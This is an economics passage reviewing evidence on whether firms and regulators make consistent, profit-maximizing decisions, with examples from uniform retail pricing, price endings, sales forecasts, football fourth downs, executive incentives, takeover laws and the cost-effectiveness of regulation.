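DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017), in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, examined the prices of 1,365 products in 9,415 American food stores from 2006 to 2014. In the average chain, customers' income per person was about $23,100 at a store near the bottom of the range and $41,600 at one near the top. Most chains still charged almost the same price for a product at every store in a given week, although they changed their prices often. A few set different prices for different states or regions. Drugstores and mass merchandisers set prices in much the same way.

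To estimate the best price for each store, DellaVigna and Gentzkow needed to know how strongly its customers responded to price. Comparing a store's prices with its sales could mislead, because a store might raise prices when demand was high. They therefore used the chain's simultaneous price changes in other parts of the country, which were largely unrelated to local demand that week. In the typical chain, a 1 percent price rise cut sales by 2.81 percent at a store with price-sensitive customers and by 2.22 percent at one with less sensitive customers.

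If a 1 percent price rise always cuts sales by e percent, the most profitable price is the item's cost multiplied by e/(e − 1). An item that costs the chain $2 should sell for $3.10 at the first store and $3.64 at the second, which is 17 percent more. Actual prices were only 0.4 percent higher at the stores where sales were less sensitive to price.

Suppose the chain charges $3.35 at both stores. To sell one more unit, a store has to cut its price slightly for everyone, so the extra unit adds only $2.16 to revenue at the first store. Selling one unit fewer would reduce revenue at the second store by $1.84. By doing both, the chain could take in 32 cents more while buying the same goods. This is the same kind of waste as using two hurdle rates for equally risky projects. But a chain that believed all its customers were equally sensitive to price would think $3.35 was the best price everywhere,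 and it would be mistaken rather than inconsistent.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain lost $16.1 million a year, or 1.6 percent of its revenue, by not adjusting prices to each store. Average prices fit their model much better across chains than within them. Chains charged about 4.2 percent more for each extra $10,000 in their customers' average income, but within a chain the difference was less than 0.5 percent. Even that small difference arose partly because customers in poorer areas buy more on sale, which lowers the average price they pay even when posted prices are identical. The chains seem to have set their overall price levels about right but mostly ignored the differences among their own stores.

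When 114 stores changed owners through mergers, each one quickly switched from its old chain's prices to its new chain's, although it served the same kind of customers as before. Some products became permanently cheaper and others permanently more expensive. Customers generally responded most to these lasting changes at the stores DellaVigna and Gentzkow had already identified as price-sensitive. This makes it less likely that the original estimates merely captured people stocking up during sales.

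People in the industry mainly attributed uniform pricing to organizational inertia and fear of annoying customers. A former executive at a national retailer described how a manager with markdown budgets and regional profit targets to meet would respond to a better pricing method: "Your science does not solve my job." DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspect that inertia matters more, because few people would ever compare prices in Akron and Milwaukee, and grocery chains that sell gasoline already charge different prices for it at different stores. Customers may accept those differences, however, because they are used to gasoline prices that vary.

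The estimated losses also assume that competitors would not respond. *An Empirical Study of National vs. Local Pricing by Chain Stores* (Li, Gordon and Netzer, 2018) shows that competitors' responses can make national pricing more profitable. If two chains set prices town by town, they will undercut each other wherever both have stores. If both commit to a national price, each charges too little in towns it has to itself but avoids a price war in the others. Using sales of digital cameras in the United States from 2007 to 2010, Li and colleagues estimated that two electronics chains that priced nationally earned 5.3 to 8.4 percent more than they would have if both had priced locally. They also estimated that a discount chain that priced locally, and faced less local competition, would have lost 8.7 percent by adopting a national price.

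A uniform price can therefore be a coherent strategy, provided that chains can commit to it. Publishing prices online and promising to match them in stores helped the electronics chains do so. This explanation fits supermarkets less well, because DellaVigna and Gentzkow found no sign that prices were more uniform in chains with more competitors nearby. Chains that stood to gain the most money from local pricing did more of it, as one would expect if changing the system had a large fixed cost.

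### Rental cars and prices ending in 99

DellaVigna and Gentzkow compare uniform pricing with other cases in which firms optimize some decisions carefully and neglect others. One case comes from a 2010 study by Sungjin Cho and John Rust of a large car rental company, which charged the same daily rate for a model regardless of the car's age or mileage. It also sold its cars while they were fairly new, even though a car loses value fastest in its early years. Cho and Rust calculated that the company would earn more by keeping cars about twice as long and renting the older ones at a discount. The company tried such discounts at several locations, and revenue there rose.

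The company's two policies are hard to reconcile. If customers would pay as much for an old car as for a new one, the company had little reason to replace its cars so soon, and otherwise it should have discounted the older cars. But it might have chosen both policies deliberately because it wanted a reputation for new cars, and damage to that reputation might not show up in a short trial.

Israeli supermarkets offer a similar case. Many stores charge 4.99 instead of 5.00 because customers give too much weight to the first digit, which is known as left-digit bias. At the start of 2014, Israel banned prices that weren't multiples of 10 agorot (a tenth of a shekel), so the highest price a store could charge below 5.00 was 4.90. Avner Strulov-Shlain, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied how supermarkets responded. According to *Firms Have Partial Knowledge* (2025), a brief from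 the university's Becker Friedman Institute (BFI), about 45 percent of prices ended in 99 before the ban and almost none ended in 00. Afterward, about 40 percent of prices moved to endings in 90, but 20 percent moved to 00.

Charging 5.00 instead of 4.90 reduced demand by 5 to 9 percent. For an item that costs the store 2.50, the higher price raises the profit on each sale by only about 4 percent, so total profit falls. Strulov-Shlain estimated that mispricing initially cost firms about 0.75 percentage points of profit. Firms recovered this profit within a year, as the share of prices ending in 00 fell to between 5 and 8 percent, and by 2018–2019 the share was around 3 percent. Some chains corrected the mistake abruptly. A product that moved from a 00 ending to a 90 ending was 15 times more likely to stay there than to move back.

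A manager who had chosen 4.99 because of left-digit bias should have seen at once that 4.90 was better than 5.00, so the stores that chose 5.00 had probably been following a custom without understanding why it worked. Chicago Booth's *A Lesson from Israel About Postpenny Pricing* quotes Strulov-Shlain's conclusion that firms priced badly because of "incomplete or incoherent models and heuristic rules." "Incomplete" seems to fit stores that had never thought about the first digit, while "incoherent" would better describe a store that had thought about it and still chose 5.00.

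American retailers also seem to understand only partly how customers respond to prices. Strulov-Shlain estimated in *More than a Penny's Worth* that customers react to a 1-cent increase from a price ending in 99 as if it were more than 20 cents. Yet only a quarter to a third of the prices in the American data ended in 99, according to Chicago Booth's *Retailers Underestimate the Power of a Penny in Pricing*, and many companies would do better with more of them.

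### Sales forecasts

A firm's beliefs can also be wrong or contradictory. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, asked 6,594 American businesses to predict how much they would sell through a large payments company over the next three months, then checked the answers against that company's records. The businesses made 18,060 forecasts between 2019 and 2024, usually with a reward of at least $25 for coming within 10 percent of actual sales. Only 18 percent of the forecasts were that close. The businesses would have done slightly better by predicting the same sales as in the previous quarter.

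On average, the forecasts were about 16 percent too high. Among businesses that answered at least eight times, the average error ranged from 37 percent too low at the 10th percentile to 51 percent too high at the 90th. A firm that always expects to sell 50 percent more than it does is badly wrong, but its plans may still be consistent with one another.

Other errors suggest that the forecasts were not based on a single, properly updated set of beliefs. A firm's sales fell outside the range between its lowest and highest forecasts 39 percent of the time. In one survey, respondents put their chance of winning the reward at 63 percent on average, more than three times the actual rate. A firm's past errors helped predict its next one, even after two years, so many owners were not learning from their results.

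Bloom and colleagues ran four randomized trials to find out what would help.

| Trial | Forecasts within 10 percent | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up recent sales before forecasting | Up 2 percentage points | Down by about a third |
| Each extra $100 of reward | Up 0.9 percentage points | Down 1.9 percentage points |
| Practice on invented businesses | No clear effect | No clear effect |
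| Considering good and bad scenarios first | No clear effect | No clear effect |

None of the improvements lasted until the next survey. Owners who had looked up their recent sales for one survey did no better in the next, although the figures were free and took less than a minute to find. Practice roughly halved errors on the invented businesses but did not make owners better at forecasting their own sales.

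The trial of rewards for accurate forecasts bears most directly on coherence. With rewards above $200, average optimism almost disappeared, but the typical error hardly shrank. Owners seem to have lowered their forecasts without learning much about their sales. A coherent decision-maker's belief about next quarter's sales would not depend on the reward for accuracy. Bloom and colleagues suggest that owners may stay optimistic to motivate themselves, their employees or investors. Some may also have answered carelessly when the reward was small, since those offered larger rewards spent more time on the question.

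The median firm in the sample had two employees, and the owner usually made the forecast. The results are therefore mostly about individual business owners rather than organizations that combine many people's judgments. Larger firms in the sample made smaller errors but were no less optimistic on average.

### Fourth downs in football

A professional American football team is a firm that faces the same measurable choice many times a season. It has four attempts, or downs, to advance the ball ten yards. On the fourth down it can kick, either to score a three-point field goal or to push the opponent back, or it can "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards. If it goes for it and fails, the opponent takes over at that spot.

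*Do Firms Maximize?* (Romer 2005) used the first quarters of 732 games from 1998 to 2000 to estimate how many points each field position was worth. A position's value depends on the points likely to come next and on the value of the position that follows, so Romer had to estimate all the values together. Early in a game, maximizing expected points is very close to maximizing the chance of winning.

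A football team on fourth down, two yards from the opponent's goal line, can kick a field goal or try for a touchdown. The field goal is almost certain. After allowing for the other team receiving the ball, a field goal is worth about 2.4 points and a touchdown about 6.4. If the team tries for a touchdown and fails, the opponent gets the ball near its own goal line, which is still worth about 1.5 points to the first team. With a three-in-seven chance of success, trying for the touchdown is worth about 3.6 points on average. It would match the field goal with only an 18 percent chance, but teams kicked all nine times they faced this choice.

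Across the whole field, Romer found 1,068 fourth downs on which going for it was better on average, and teams kicked on 959 of them. When kicking was better, teams went for it only 9 times out of 1,604. Competition should have removed these errors if it removes errors anywhere, since coaches earn millions, often lose their jobs and can study each other's decisions.

Later work has mostly supported Romer's conclusion, with some doubt about the size of the error. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation*, a 2023 review, describes near-universal agreement that teams have been too cautious. But it also cites Michael Lopez's 2020 point that the usual data record distances in whole yards, whereas a coach can see whether the team needs a yard or an inch. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023), in *Analytics, have some humility*, found that a few thousand games are too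 few to identify the best choice in many situations. They could identify it confidently for only 48 percent of fourth downs from 2018 to 2022. On those downs, coaches were right 91 percent of the time when they should have kicked but only 49 percent when they should have gone for it.

The methods differ, but 49 percent is far above the 10 percent in Romer's data. Coaches have continued to go for it more often. In October 2026, Dan Campbell of the Detroit Lions went for it from his own 24-yard line, a choice that would once have seemed reckless. Smith (2026), in *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down even more*, reported that Johnson was doing so more often than Campbell.

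Coaches who almost always kicked could have been consistent. They may have feared the blame for a failed attempt more than they valued a slightly better chance of winning, which would be a failure of fidelity. But *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) provides some evidence of inconsistency, reporting that coaches' tolerance for risk has risen more in the opponent's half of the field than in their own. If a coach accepts a given risk to the chance of winning in one half but refuses it in the other, no single attitude to risk explains both decisions.

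### Managers with different attitudes to risk

A company's willingness to take a risk may depend on which manager decides. In a 1966 *Harvard Business Review* article, Ralph Swalm described interviews with about 100 executives on which gambles they would take with their companies' money. Executives in the same company differed widely. One executive at a very large industrial firm would have turned down an even chance of gaining $300,000 or losing $60,000.

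Suppose a bolder colleague accepts an even chance of gaining $300,000 or losing $250,000. The company then rejects the first gamble and accepts the second, although the first is better for anyone who prefers more money to less. Each manager may be consistent, but no single set of values over the company's money fits both decisions. Some of Swalm's executives explained that a gamble could be good for the company but bad for their own careers.

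In *Misbehaving* (2015), the economist Richard Thaler describes asking 23 executives, each in charge of a different part of one company, whether they would accept an investment with an even chance of making $2 million or losing $1 million. Only three would. The chief executive wanted all 23 to accept. Together the investments would make an average of $11.5 million, and if they were independent, the chance of an overall loss would be less than 5 percent. But each executive had a 50 percent chance of having to explain a loss of $1 million.

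In a larger survey reported in 2012, Tim Koller, Dan Lovallo and Zane Williams of the consulting firm McKinsey asked 1,500 managers about a $100 million investment that would either return $400 million or lose everything. Someone who cared only about the average result would accept up to a 75 percent chance of loss, but the managers would accept only about 18 percent. When the amounts were a tenth as large, the figure was 19 percent, even though a large company can absorb a $10 million loss much more easily than a $100 million one.

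The questions were hypothetical, and companies rarely let one manager decide alone on an investment of that size. Senior managers can reject reckless proposals, but they never see the good ones that cautious managers don't submit. Their review will therefore correct excessive risk-taking more reliably than excessive caution, unless the company sets one risk tolerance for everyone.

### Capital spread across divisions

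Head offices also allocate money among their divisions, in what economists call an internal capital market. A coherent company that cared only about profit would move money until the last dollar earned the same return in every division, after allowing for risk. Outsiders cannot observe that return, so researchers use Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. A high q suggests that investors expect new investment to be profitable. Since a division has no share price, researchers usually give it the typical q of independent companies in its industry.

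Many conglomerates seemed to spread their money too evenly across divisions. David Scharfstein reported in 1998 that their divisions in industries with a high Tobin's q, a sign of good investment opportunities, invested less than independent companies did, while their divisions in low-q industries invested more. Economists call this pattern corporate socialism. In the same year, Hyun-Han Shin and René Stulz found that a division's investment depended much more on its own cash flow than on that of the company's other divisions, and that divisions with the best prospects got no special priority.

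Critics replied that the measure of prospects was inaccurate. A conglomerate's software division might sell only an aging payroll program, so a small budget could be right even if the software industry had excellent prospects. Such errors make even a company that allocates its money perfectly seem to give prospects too little weight. Toni Whited corrected for this kind of error in 2001 and found no remaining evidence that conglomerates allocated money inefficiently.

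Judith Chevalier studied pairs of companies before they merged and found some of the investment patterns that others had attributed to cross-subsidies, even though the companies had no common head office to move money between them. Vojislav Maksimovic and Gordon Phillips studied individual factories, which let them avoid using industry-wide values of q. In 2002 they found that the growth of most conglomerates was consistent with an efficient use of resources.

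In 2010 Oguzhan Ozbas and Scharfstein compared conglomerates' unrelated divisions with independent companies of similar size, age and profitability. In high-q industries, the divisions still invested less than the independent companies, especially when top managers owned little of the conglomerate. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but a division may have worse prospects than an independent company that resembles it on those measures.

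Dirk Bardolet, Craig Fox and Lovallo avoided the need to measure prospects. In experiments published in 2011, they asked people to divide a company's capital among its businesses and varied only how the company grouped them. People leaned toward giving each listed unit an equal share. Suppose a company makes trucks, cars and motorcycles. Someone who splits the budget evenly gives trucks a third if the company lists three divisions, but half if it lists trucks as one division and cars and motorcycles as another. The businesses and their prospects are identical in both cases, so no single view of what they are worth can explain the difference.

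## Measured agency costs and the effect of competition

Football coaches and corporate executives sometimes turn down good gambles because a failure would hurt their own careers. The resulting loss to the owners is an agency cost. The agency model explains why such costs arise, but we need data to find out how large they are and whether competition keeps them small.

### Chief executives' pay

Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, estimated how much an American chief executive's wealth changed when shareholders' wealth changed. They counted pay, options, shares and the risk of dismissal. For every $1,000 that shareholders gained or lost, the chief executive gained or lost $3.25. Most of this incentive came from shares the executive owned, although most chief executives held only a tiny fraction of their company. Their companion article, *CEO Incentives*,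 added that chief executives' pay varied no more than ordinary employees' pay.

Jensen and Meckling's founder, who kept 60 percent of the shares, would refuse any luxury worth less than 60 cents for each dollar it cost the company. A chief executive who loses $3.25 for every $1,000 that shareholders lose would refuse only luxuries worth less than a third of a cent per dollar. A $10 million company jet would cost that executive $32,500.

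Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman replied in *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?* that pay depended strongly on performance. They studied large American companies from 1980 to 1994 and counted changes in the value of executives' shares and options as part of pay. According to NBER's *CEO Pay is Linked to Firm Performance Via Stock Options* (1998), a 10 percent rise in a company's value went with a 12 percent rise in the chief executive's compensation in 1980 and a 39 percent rise in 1994.

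Both findings can be right. If a chief executive receives $3.25 for every $1,000 increase in the company's value, a 10 percent gain at a $10 billion company is worth $3.25 million to that executive. This is a strong reason to choose the right strategy for the company. But the executive bears only $3.25 of every $1,000 spent on a company jet, and so has almost no reason to refuse it.

A small share may also be the best contract available. In the standard agency model, the best share falls as luck plays a larger part in the results. A $10 billion company might gain or lose $2 billion in a year for reasons its managers don't control, and an executive with a 40 percent stake would gain or lose $800 million. The $3.25 figure therefore measures the strength of an incentive, not the harm caused by its weakness. Higher-paid executives also don't reliably produce better results. *Performance for pay?*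 reports that companies in the top tenth for chief executives' pay, after adjusting for industry and size, had stock returns about 9 percent below expectations over the next three years.

### Managers protected from takeover

To measure the harm, researchers need to see what managers do when owners lose some of their power over them. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) studied such a change in American takeover law. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 states passed "business combination" laws, which stopped a hostile buyer from merging with the company or selling its assets for three to five years unless the board had agreed beforehand. Buyers often sold a company's assets to pay for the takeover, so the laws should have deterred some of them.

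Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by a company incorporated in California. A recession in New York would affect both, but Delaware's 1988 law protected only the first company's managers. Their data covered American factories from 1976 to 1995.

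| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | Up 1.3 percent |
| Wages in head offices and other support offices | Up about 4 percent |
| Yearly chance of closing or selling a factory (average 9 percent) | Down 2.5 percentage points |
| Yearly chance that a factory was newly built or bought (average 6.5 percent) | Down 1.9 percentage points |
| Factory's productivity rank in its industry | Down 1.3 percentiles |
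| Return on capital (average 21 percent) | Down 0.8 percentage points |

The protected companies opened fewer factories, closed fewer and stayed about the same size. Managers who wanted to build empires would have used their new security to expand. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the typical manager wanted a quiet life, without the trouble of fighting unions over closures or finding new projects. Employment in head offices and support offices rose by around a tenth, which was the only sign of empire building.

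The loss of profit was small, at about 4 percent of the average return on capital, and uncertain. When Bertrand and Mullainathan allowed for different yearly shocks to large and small factories, the estimated fall shrank from 0.8 percentage points to 0.2, which could easily be chance. The fall in productivity was more robust.

Catan and Kahan, in *The Law and Finance of Antitakeover Statutes*, later questioned whether the laws had protected anyone, arguing that finance researchers had overlooked the defenses companies already had. The most important is the poison pill, which lets a company issue new shares to every shareholder except the hostile buyer, making a takeover far too expensive. A board can usually adopt one within a day, and Delaware's highest court upheld the practice in 1985, three years before the state passed its business combination law.

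Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, found another problem. Until the Supreme Court effectively struck them down in 1982, 38 states had stronger antitakeover laws. These earlier laws had covered about 90 percent of the companies in a standard database that later came under business combination laws. So in nearly half the years that Bertrand and Mullainathan treated as unprotected, most managers were very well protected. Karpoff and Wittry tested seven outcomes that other researchers had linked to business combination laws, and four of the links lost statistical significance once they controlled for the legal background.

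The statistical method can also mislead because states passed their laws at different times. Suppose a law reduces returns by one percentage point in its first year and by another point each year after. State A passes the law in 1985 and State B in 1988. In 1988 returns fall by one point in both states, so a researcher who uses A as the comparison for B will conclude that B's law had no effect. If the law's effect changes over time in other ways, the same error can make a harmful law look beneficial.

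*State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (Baker 2023) reanalyzed Karpoff and Wittry's seven outcomes with methods that avoid such comparisons. Almost all the estimated effects of business combination laws were close to zero or had begun before the laws passed. The latest version, *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions* (2025), reaches the same conclusion.

Baker used company accounts and did not retest the wages or productivity of individual factories. But if the laws hardly changed managers' security, neither set of results can show how much slack secure managers would take. Real protection might help some companies. *The Effect of Takeover Protection in Quiet Life and Bonding Firms* cites evidence that such protection encourages important business partners to invest in the relationship. For example, a supplier might build a plant next door if it doesn't expect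 a new owner to cancel the contract.

### Sales bonuses

Agency costs are easier to see in sales records, because researchers can observe each employee's incentives and actions. In 1998 Paul Oyer compared manufacturers whose financial years ended in different months, which let him separate the effect of deadlines from ordinary seasonal demand. Sales tended to rise at the end of a company's financial year and dip at the start of the next, as one would expect if employees hurried or delayed sales to meet annual targets.

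Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, measured how much a leading seller of business software lost when its salespeople timed deals to raise their commissions. The company paid a higher commission rate as a salesperson's sales for the quarter grew. Suppose the rate is 2 percent on the first $1 million and 20 percent after that. A salesperson who has already sold $1 million this quarter would earn $10,000 by waiting until next quarter to sell a customer $500,000 of software. Closing the deal now at a 30 percent discount would earn the salesperson $70,000, though the company would receive only $350,000. Larkin found that salespeople accepted much lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal, which cost the company 6 to 8 percent of its revenue.

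That estimate doesn't count any extra effort the commissions encouraged, so the company might still have lost money by abolishing them. But the pricing was inconsistent as well as against the owners' interests, because two identical customers could pay different prices depending on how well each one's salesperson had done that quarter.

Supervisors may not prevent this, because they have targets too. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, studied sales managers at 244 firms. A manager close to a team target gains by keeping a weak salesperson who might bring in one more sale, or by lowering that person's quota. Benson estimated that these motives explained 13 to 15 percent of the decisions to keep poor performers or adjust their quotas.

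*The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce) reports an experiment at 294 car dealerships. Researchers randomly chose which dealers received their sales bonus afterward, as usual, and which received the same amount in advance but had to return it if they missed their target. Because people usually dislike losing money more than they like gaining it, some economists expected prepayment to increase sales. Instead, it reduced sales by 5 percent, or $45 million over four months, apparently because it encouraged gaming. A dealership that simply maximized its income would have had little reason to respond to the change.

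### The argument from natural selection

Economists have long argued that competition limits all such waste. Armen Alchian's classic 1950 version of the argument does not require managers to be rational. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where travelers will still be driving the next day, even though none of them planned the trip. Similarly, firms that happen to suit their market make profits and survive, and others copy them.

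Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists may assume firms act as if they maximized profit. He compared this to assuming that the leaves on a tree grow as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as possible, though leaves calculate nothing. Managers might decide by habit or chance, he reasoned, but the firms whose habits come closest to maximizing profit will grow and the rest will shrink. Alchian had made the weaker claim that survivors make some profit and do better than their rivals, which is compatible with much waste if the rivals are wasteful too.

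Sidney Winter objected in 1964 that selection can favor a good decision only if the firm keeps making it. A firm that chooses well by luck may choose badly next year, after it has expanded. Selection therefore works on habits, and a habit that suits one set of conditions may fail in another, as many Israeli supermarkets found after the ban on prices ending in 99.

Selection also cannot favor a practice that no firm has adopted. When almost every football team kicked on fourth down, a coach who kicked too often was no worse than his rivals and no more likely to lose his job. Competition began to reward kicking less often only after some coaches had tried it.

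A better firm may take a long time to displace the others. Suppose two firms start at the same size and reinvest all their profits, one earning 10 percent a year and the other 8 percent. After ten years the better firm is only 20 percent larger, and after fifty years the weaker firm is still 40 percent as large as the better one. The weaker firm would disappear much faster if competition pushed prices below its costs, so the strength of the argument from competition depends on how far prices fall.

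### What happens under competition

Chad Syverson found in 2004 that in the average narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity produced almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. If competition quickly removed inefficient producers, those that remained would be about equally productive. Part of the gap may come from differences in quality or price, since researchers usually measure a factory's output by its sales.

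Ready-mixed concrete avoids much of this problem because it is nearly the same everywhere. It is also expensive to transport, so plants compete only with others nearby. In *Market Structure and Productivity*, Syverson compared local markets across the United States. Where plants were close together, average productivity was higher, the gaps between plants were smaller, and the least productive plants were more productive than their counterparts elsewhere. Syverson attributed this to selection, in which customers who can easily switch suppliers drive the least productive plants out of business.

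The same pattern could arise if competition made managers work harder. Backus (*Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, 2020) returned to the concrete industry to separate the two explanations. If selection were responsible, productive plants should gain more business in competitive markets, and correcting for the closure of weak plants should remove much of the link between competition and productivity. The productivity gains should also be concentrated at the bottom of the productivity range. Backus found no evidence that selection was stronger in competitive markets. Competition seemed to make plants more productive directly, perhaps through better management or more specialization.

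For almost a century, American and Canadian iron-ore mines around the Great Lakes faced no foreign competition for the business of nearby steelmakers. In the early 1980s, Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago at much lower prices. Output per worker at the Great Lakes mines, which had barely changed in the previous decade, doubled within a few years. In a 2005 study, James Schmitz traced most of the gains to new work practices. Under the old rules, for example, some mines employed more repair workers than they needed because machine operators were not allowed to do simple repairs. Managers and unions had tolerated this waste for years, but they removed much of it once they feared the mines would close.

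Management surveys fit this account. In 2007 Nick Bloom and John Van Reenen published scores for 732 manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, based on interviews about 18 practices such as setting targets and dealing with poor performers. Bad management was more common where competition was weak and in family firms that had passed control to the eldest son. Bloom and Van Reenen calculated that these two factors together accounted for about half of the long tail of badly managed firms. Surveys like this one cannot show that competition caused the difference. Later trials tested a separate question, whether better management raises productivity.

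Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller's *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* examined whether the effects of takeover laws depended on competition. After a state passed a business combination law, firms in industries with little competition became less profitable, and their wages, input costs and overhead rose. Firms in competitive industries showed no significant change. One would expect this pattern if competition kept managers from slacking. However, the study relies on the same laws that, by Baker's estimates, had little effect on companies anywhere.

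### Competition and consistency

The evidence that competition makes firms more effective is fairly strong, particularly for the mines and the concrete plants. Competition probably also makes firms serve their owners' interest in profit more faithfully, since overstaffing and comfortable work rules benefit other people at the owners' expense. But managers may raise productivity to save their own jobs and still spend too much on themselves, and neither Schmitz nor Backus measured that spending.

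Productivity is even weaker evidence of consistency. A manager who always chooses the quiet life is as consistent as one who always chooses profit. If competition makes the first manager behave like the second, the firm's goal has changed, but its choices are no more consistent. Differences between rival firms don't show inconsistency either, because rivals are separate decision-makers.

Differences within a firm are more informative. Bloom, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in 2019 that about 40 percent of the variation in management practices across some 35,000 American factories was between factories of the same company. Some of these factories may have needed different practices, and some of the variation may be survey error. Any remaining variation would mean that companies use good methods in some factories and neglect them in others where they would work just as well.

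Competition should reduce such differences if it forces firms to maximize profit, because inconsistent choices waste money. In practice, competition still allows considerable waste. American grocery chains compete for the same shoppers every week, yet most forgo profit by charging nearly uniform prices across their stores.

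## Consistency checks on regulators, adjudicators and underwriters

Researchers can check whether an institution treats like cases alike without estimating what its best decisions would have been, so they can run this check on regulators and courts, whose goals are often vague or disputed. By contrast, to work out how much profit a grocery chain forgoes, they have to estimate its most profitable prices.

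### Cost per life saved

A government whose departments pay very different amounts to save a life could save more lives with the same money. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected cost estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

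Tammy Tengs and John Graham, who directed the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, then estimated how many lives were lost because of this spread. For the 185 measures with national data, they asked experts how widely each was used. In a 1997 report published by the think tank NCPA, Tengs estimated that these measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. The same money could have saved about 1.23 million years if it had all gone to the most cost-effective measures. The difference, which Graham called "statistical murder," came to about 60,000 lives a year.

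The report's examples include the following.

| Measure | Cost per life-year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell screening for black newborns | $236 | 80 percent received it |
| Safer work practices in electric power generation | $59,000 | Not in force |
| Radiation controls at phosphorus plants | $5.4 million | In force |
| Benzene controls in waste operations | $19 million | In force |
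| Benzene controls at chemical plants' vents | $530 million | Rejected |

Some of this evidence is not about a single decision-maker, because hospitals, patients and companies pay for many of the measures. No official could take $45,000 from a phosphorus plant and spend it on screening babies. Tengs therefore repeated the analysis with 139 federal regulations that agencies had at least considered. The regulations in force cost $4.11 billion a year and saved 94,000 years of life. The best selection from the 139 would have saved 211,000 years of life for the same cost.

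Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found a serious problem with these figures. Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental rules, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put only 11 of those into effect. Yet Tengs told the Senate that the study had assumed no implementation for only 20 of the 185. The study must therefore have counted spending on at least 59 rules that never took effect, then "moved" that money to better uses. Tengs replied that, according to the experts, companies might have adopted some of the controls without a rule. Heinzerling found it implausible that companies would adopt such expensive measures voluntarily.

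The longer list of 587 measures has a related weakness as evidence of inconsistency. Nine of its ten most expensive entries were controls on toxic substances that no agency ever adopted. A consistent agency would turn down a rule that costs billions of dollars per life-year, so the spread of costs among all the options is little evidence of how agencies choose. Some of the spread also comes from disagreement among analysts. The list includes arsenic controls at glass factories twice, once at $2.3 million per life-year and once at $51 million.

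Heinzerling also criticized the tables for leaving out nonfatal illness and damage to ecosystems, and for reducing the value of future benefits by 5 percent for each year of delay. At that rate, preventing a death 30 years from now counts as saving less than a quarter of a life. A rule that prevented such deaths at $2 million each would appear to cost about $8.6 million per life. An agency that valued present and future lives equally could therefore be consistent and still look wasteful in the table, especially if it regulated substances that cause cancer decades later.

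Only a small part of the estimated loss comes from inconsistency inside the EPA. Heinzerling calculated from Tengs's figures that moving money among the EPA's programs would save less than 2 percent of the 60,000 lives. Most of the gain would come from spending more on medicine and injury prevention, which are largely the responsibility of other institutions.

Morrall (2003), in *Saving Lives*, examined 76 rules that the federal government issued between 1967 and 2001, which avoided the problem of rules that never took effect. Cost-effectiveness still varied widely, and rules aimed at accidents and heart disease were more cost-effective than those aimed at cancer. Many of the objections about uncounted benefits apply here too, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole range.

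In *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, Van Houtven and Cropper (1996) studied EPA decisions under three laws, two of which required the agency to balance costs against benefits while the third forbade it. They estimated how a rule's cost and the number of cancer cases it would prevent affected the chance that the EPA would adopt it. If preventing one more case raises that chance as much as cutting the cost by $10 million, the agency is acting as if preventing a case were worth $10 million. Costs and benefits affected decisions under all three laws, so the EPA seems to have traded them off even where this was forbidden, but the implied value of preventing a case varied widely. Congress is partly responsible for this inconsistency because it gave the agency different instructions for different hazards.

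### The official value of a statistical life

Agencies could avoid such differences by agreeing on a price in advance. American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example in which 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

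Federal agencies' official values for a statistical life used to differ widely but are now much closer. EPA staff alone had used figures from $400,000 to $7 million, according to ACUS's *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988). The Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $13.7 million for 2024, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date. Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026) gives the Department of Health and Human Services' values as $14.0 million for 2025 and $14.1 million for 2026, with an uncertainty range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or roughly $12 million in 2025 dollars before any adjustment for higher incomes.

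In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's in some of its calculations. The Department of Transportation makes no such distinction, so preventing a child's death from a faulty crib would have counted for about twice as much as preventing the same child's death in a car. The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026, citing consistency with other agencies, thin evidence, and the oddity of a value that halves on a person's eighteenth birthday (Federal Register, 2026).

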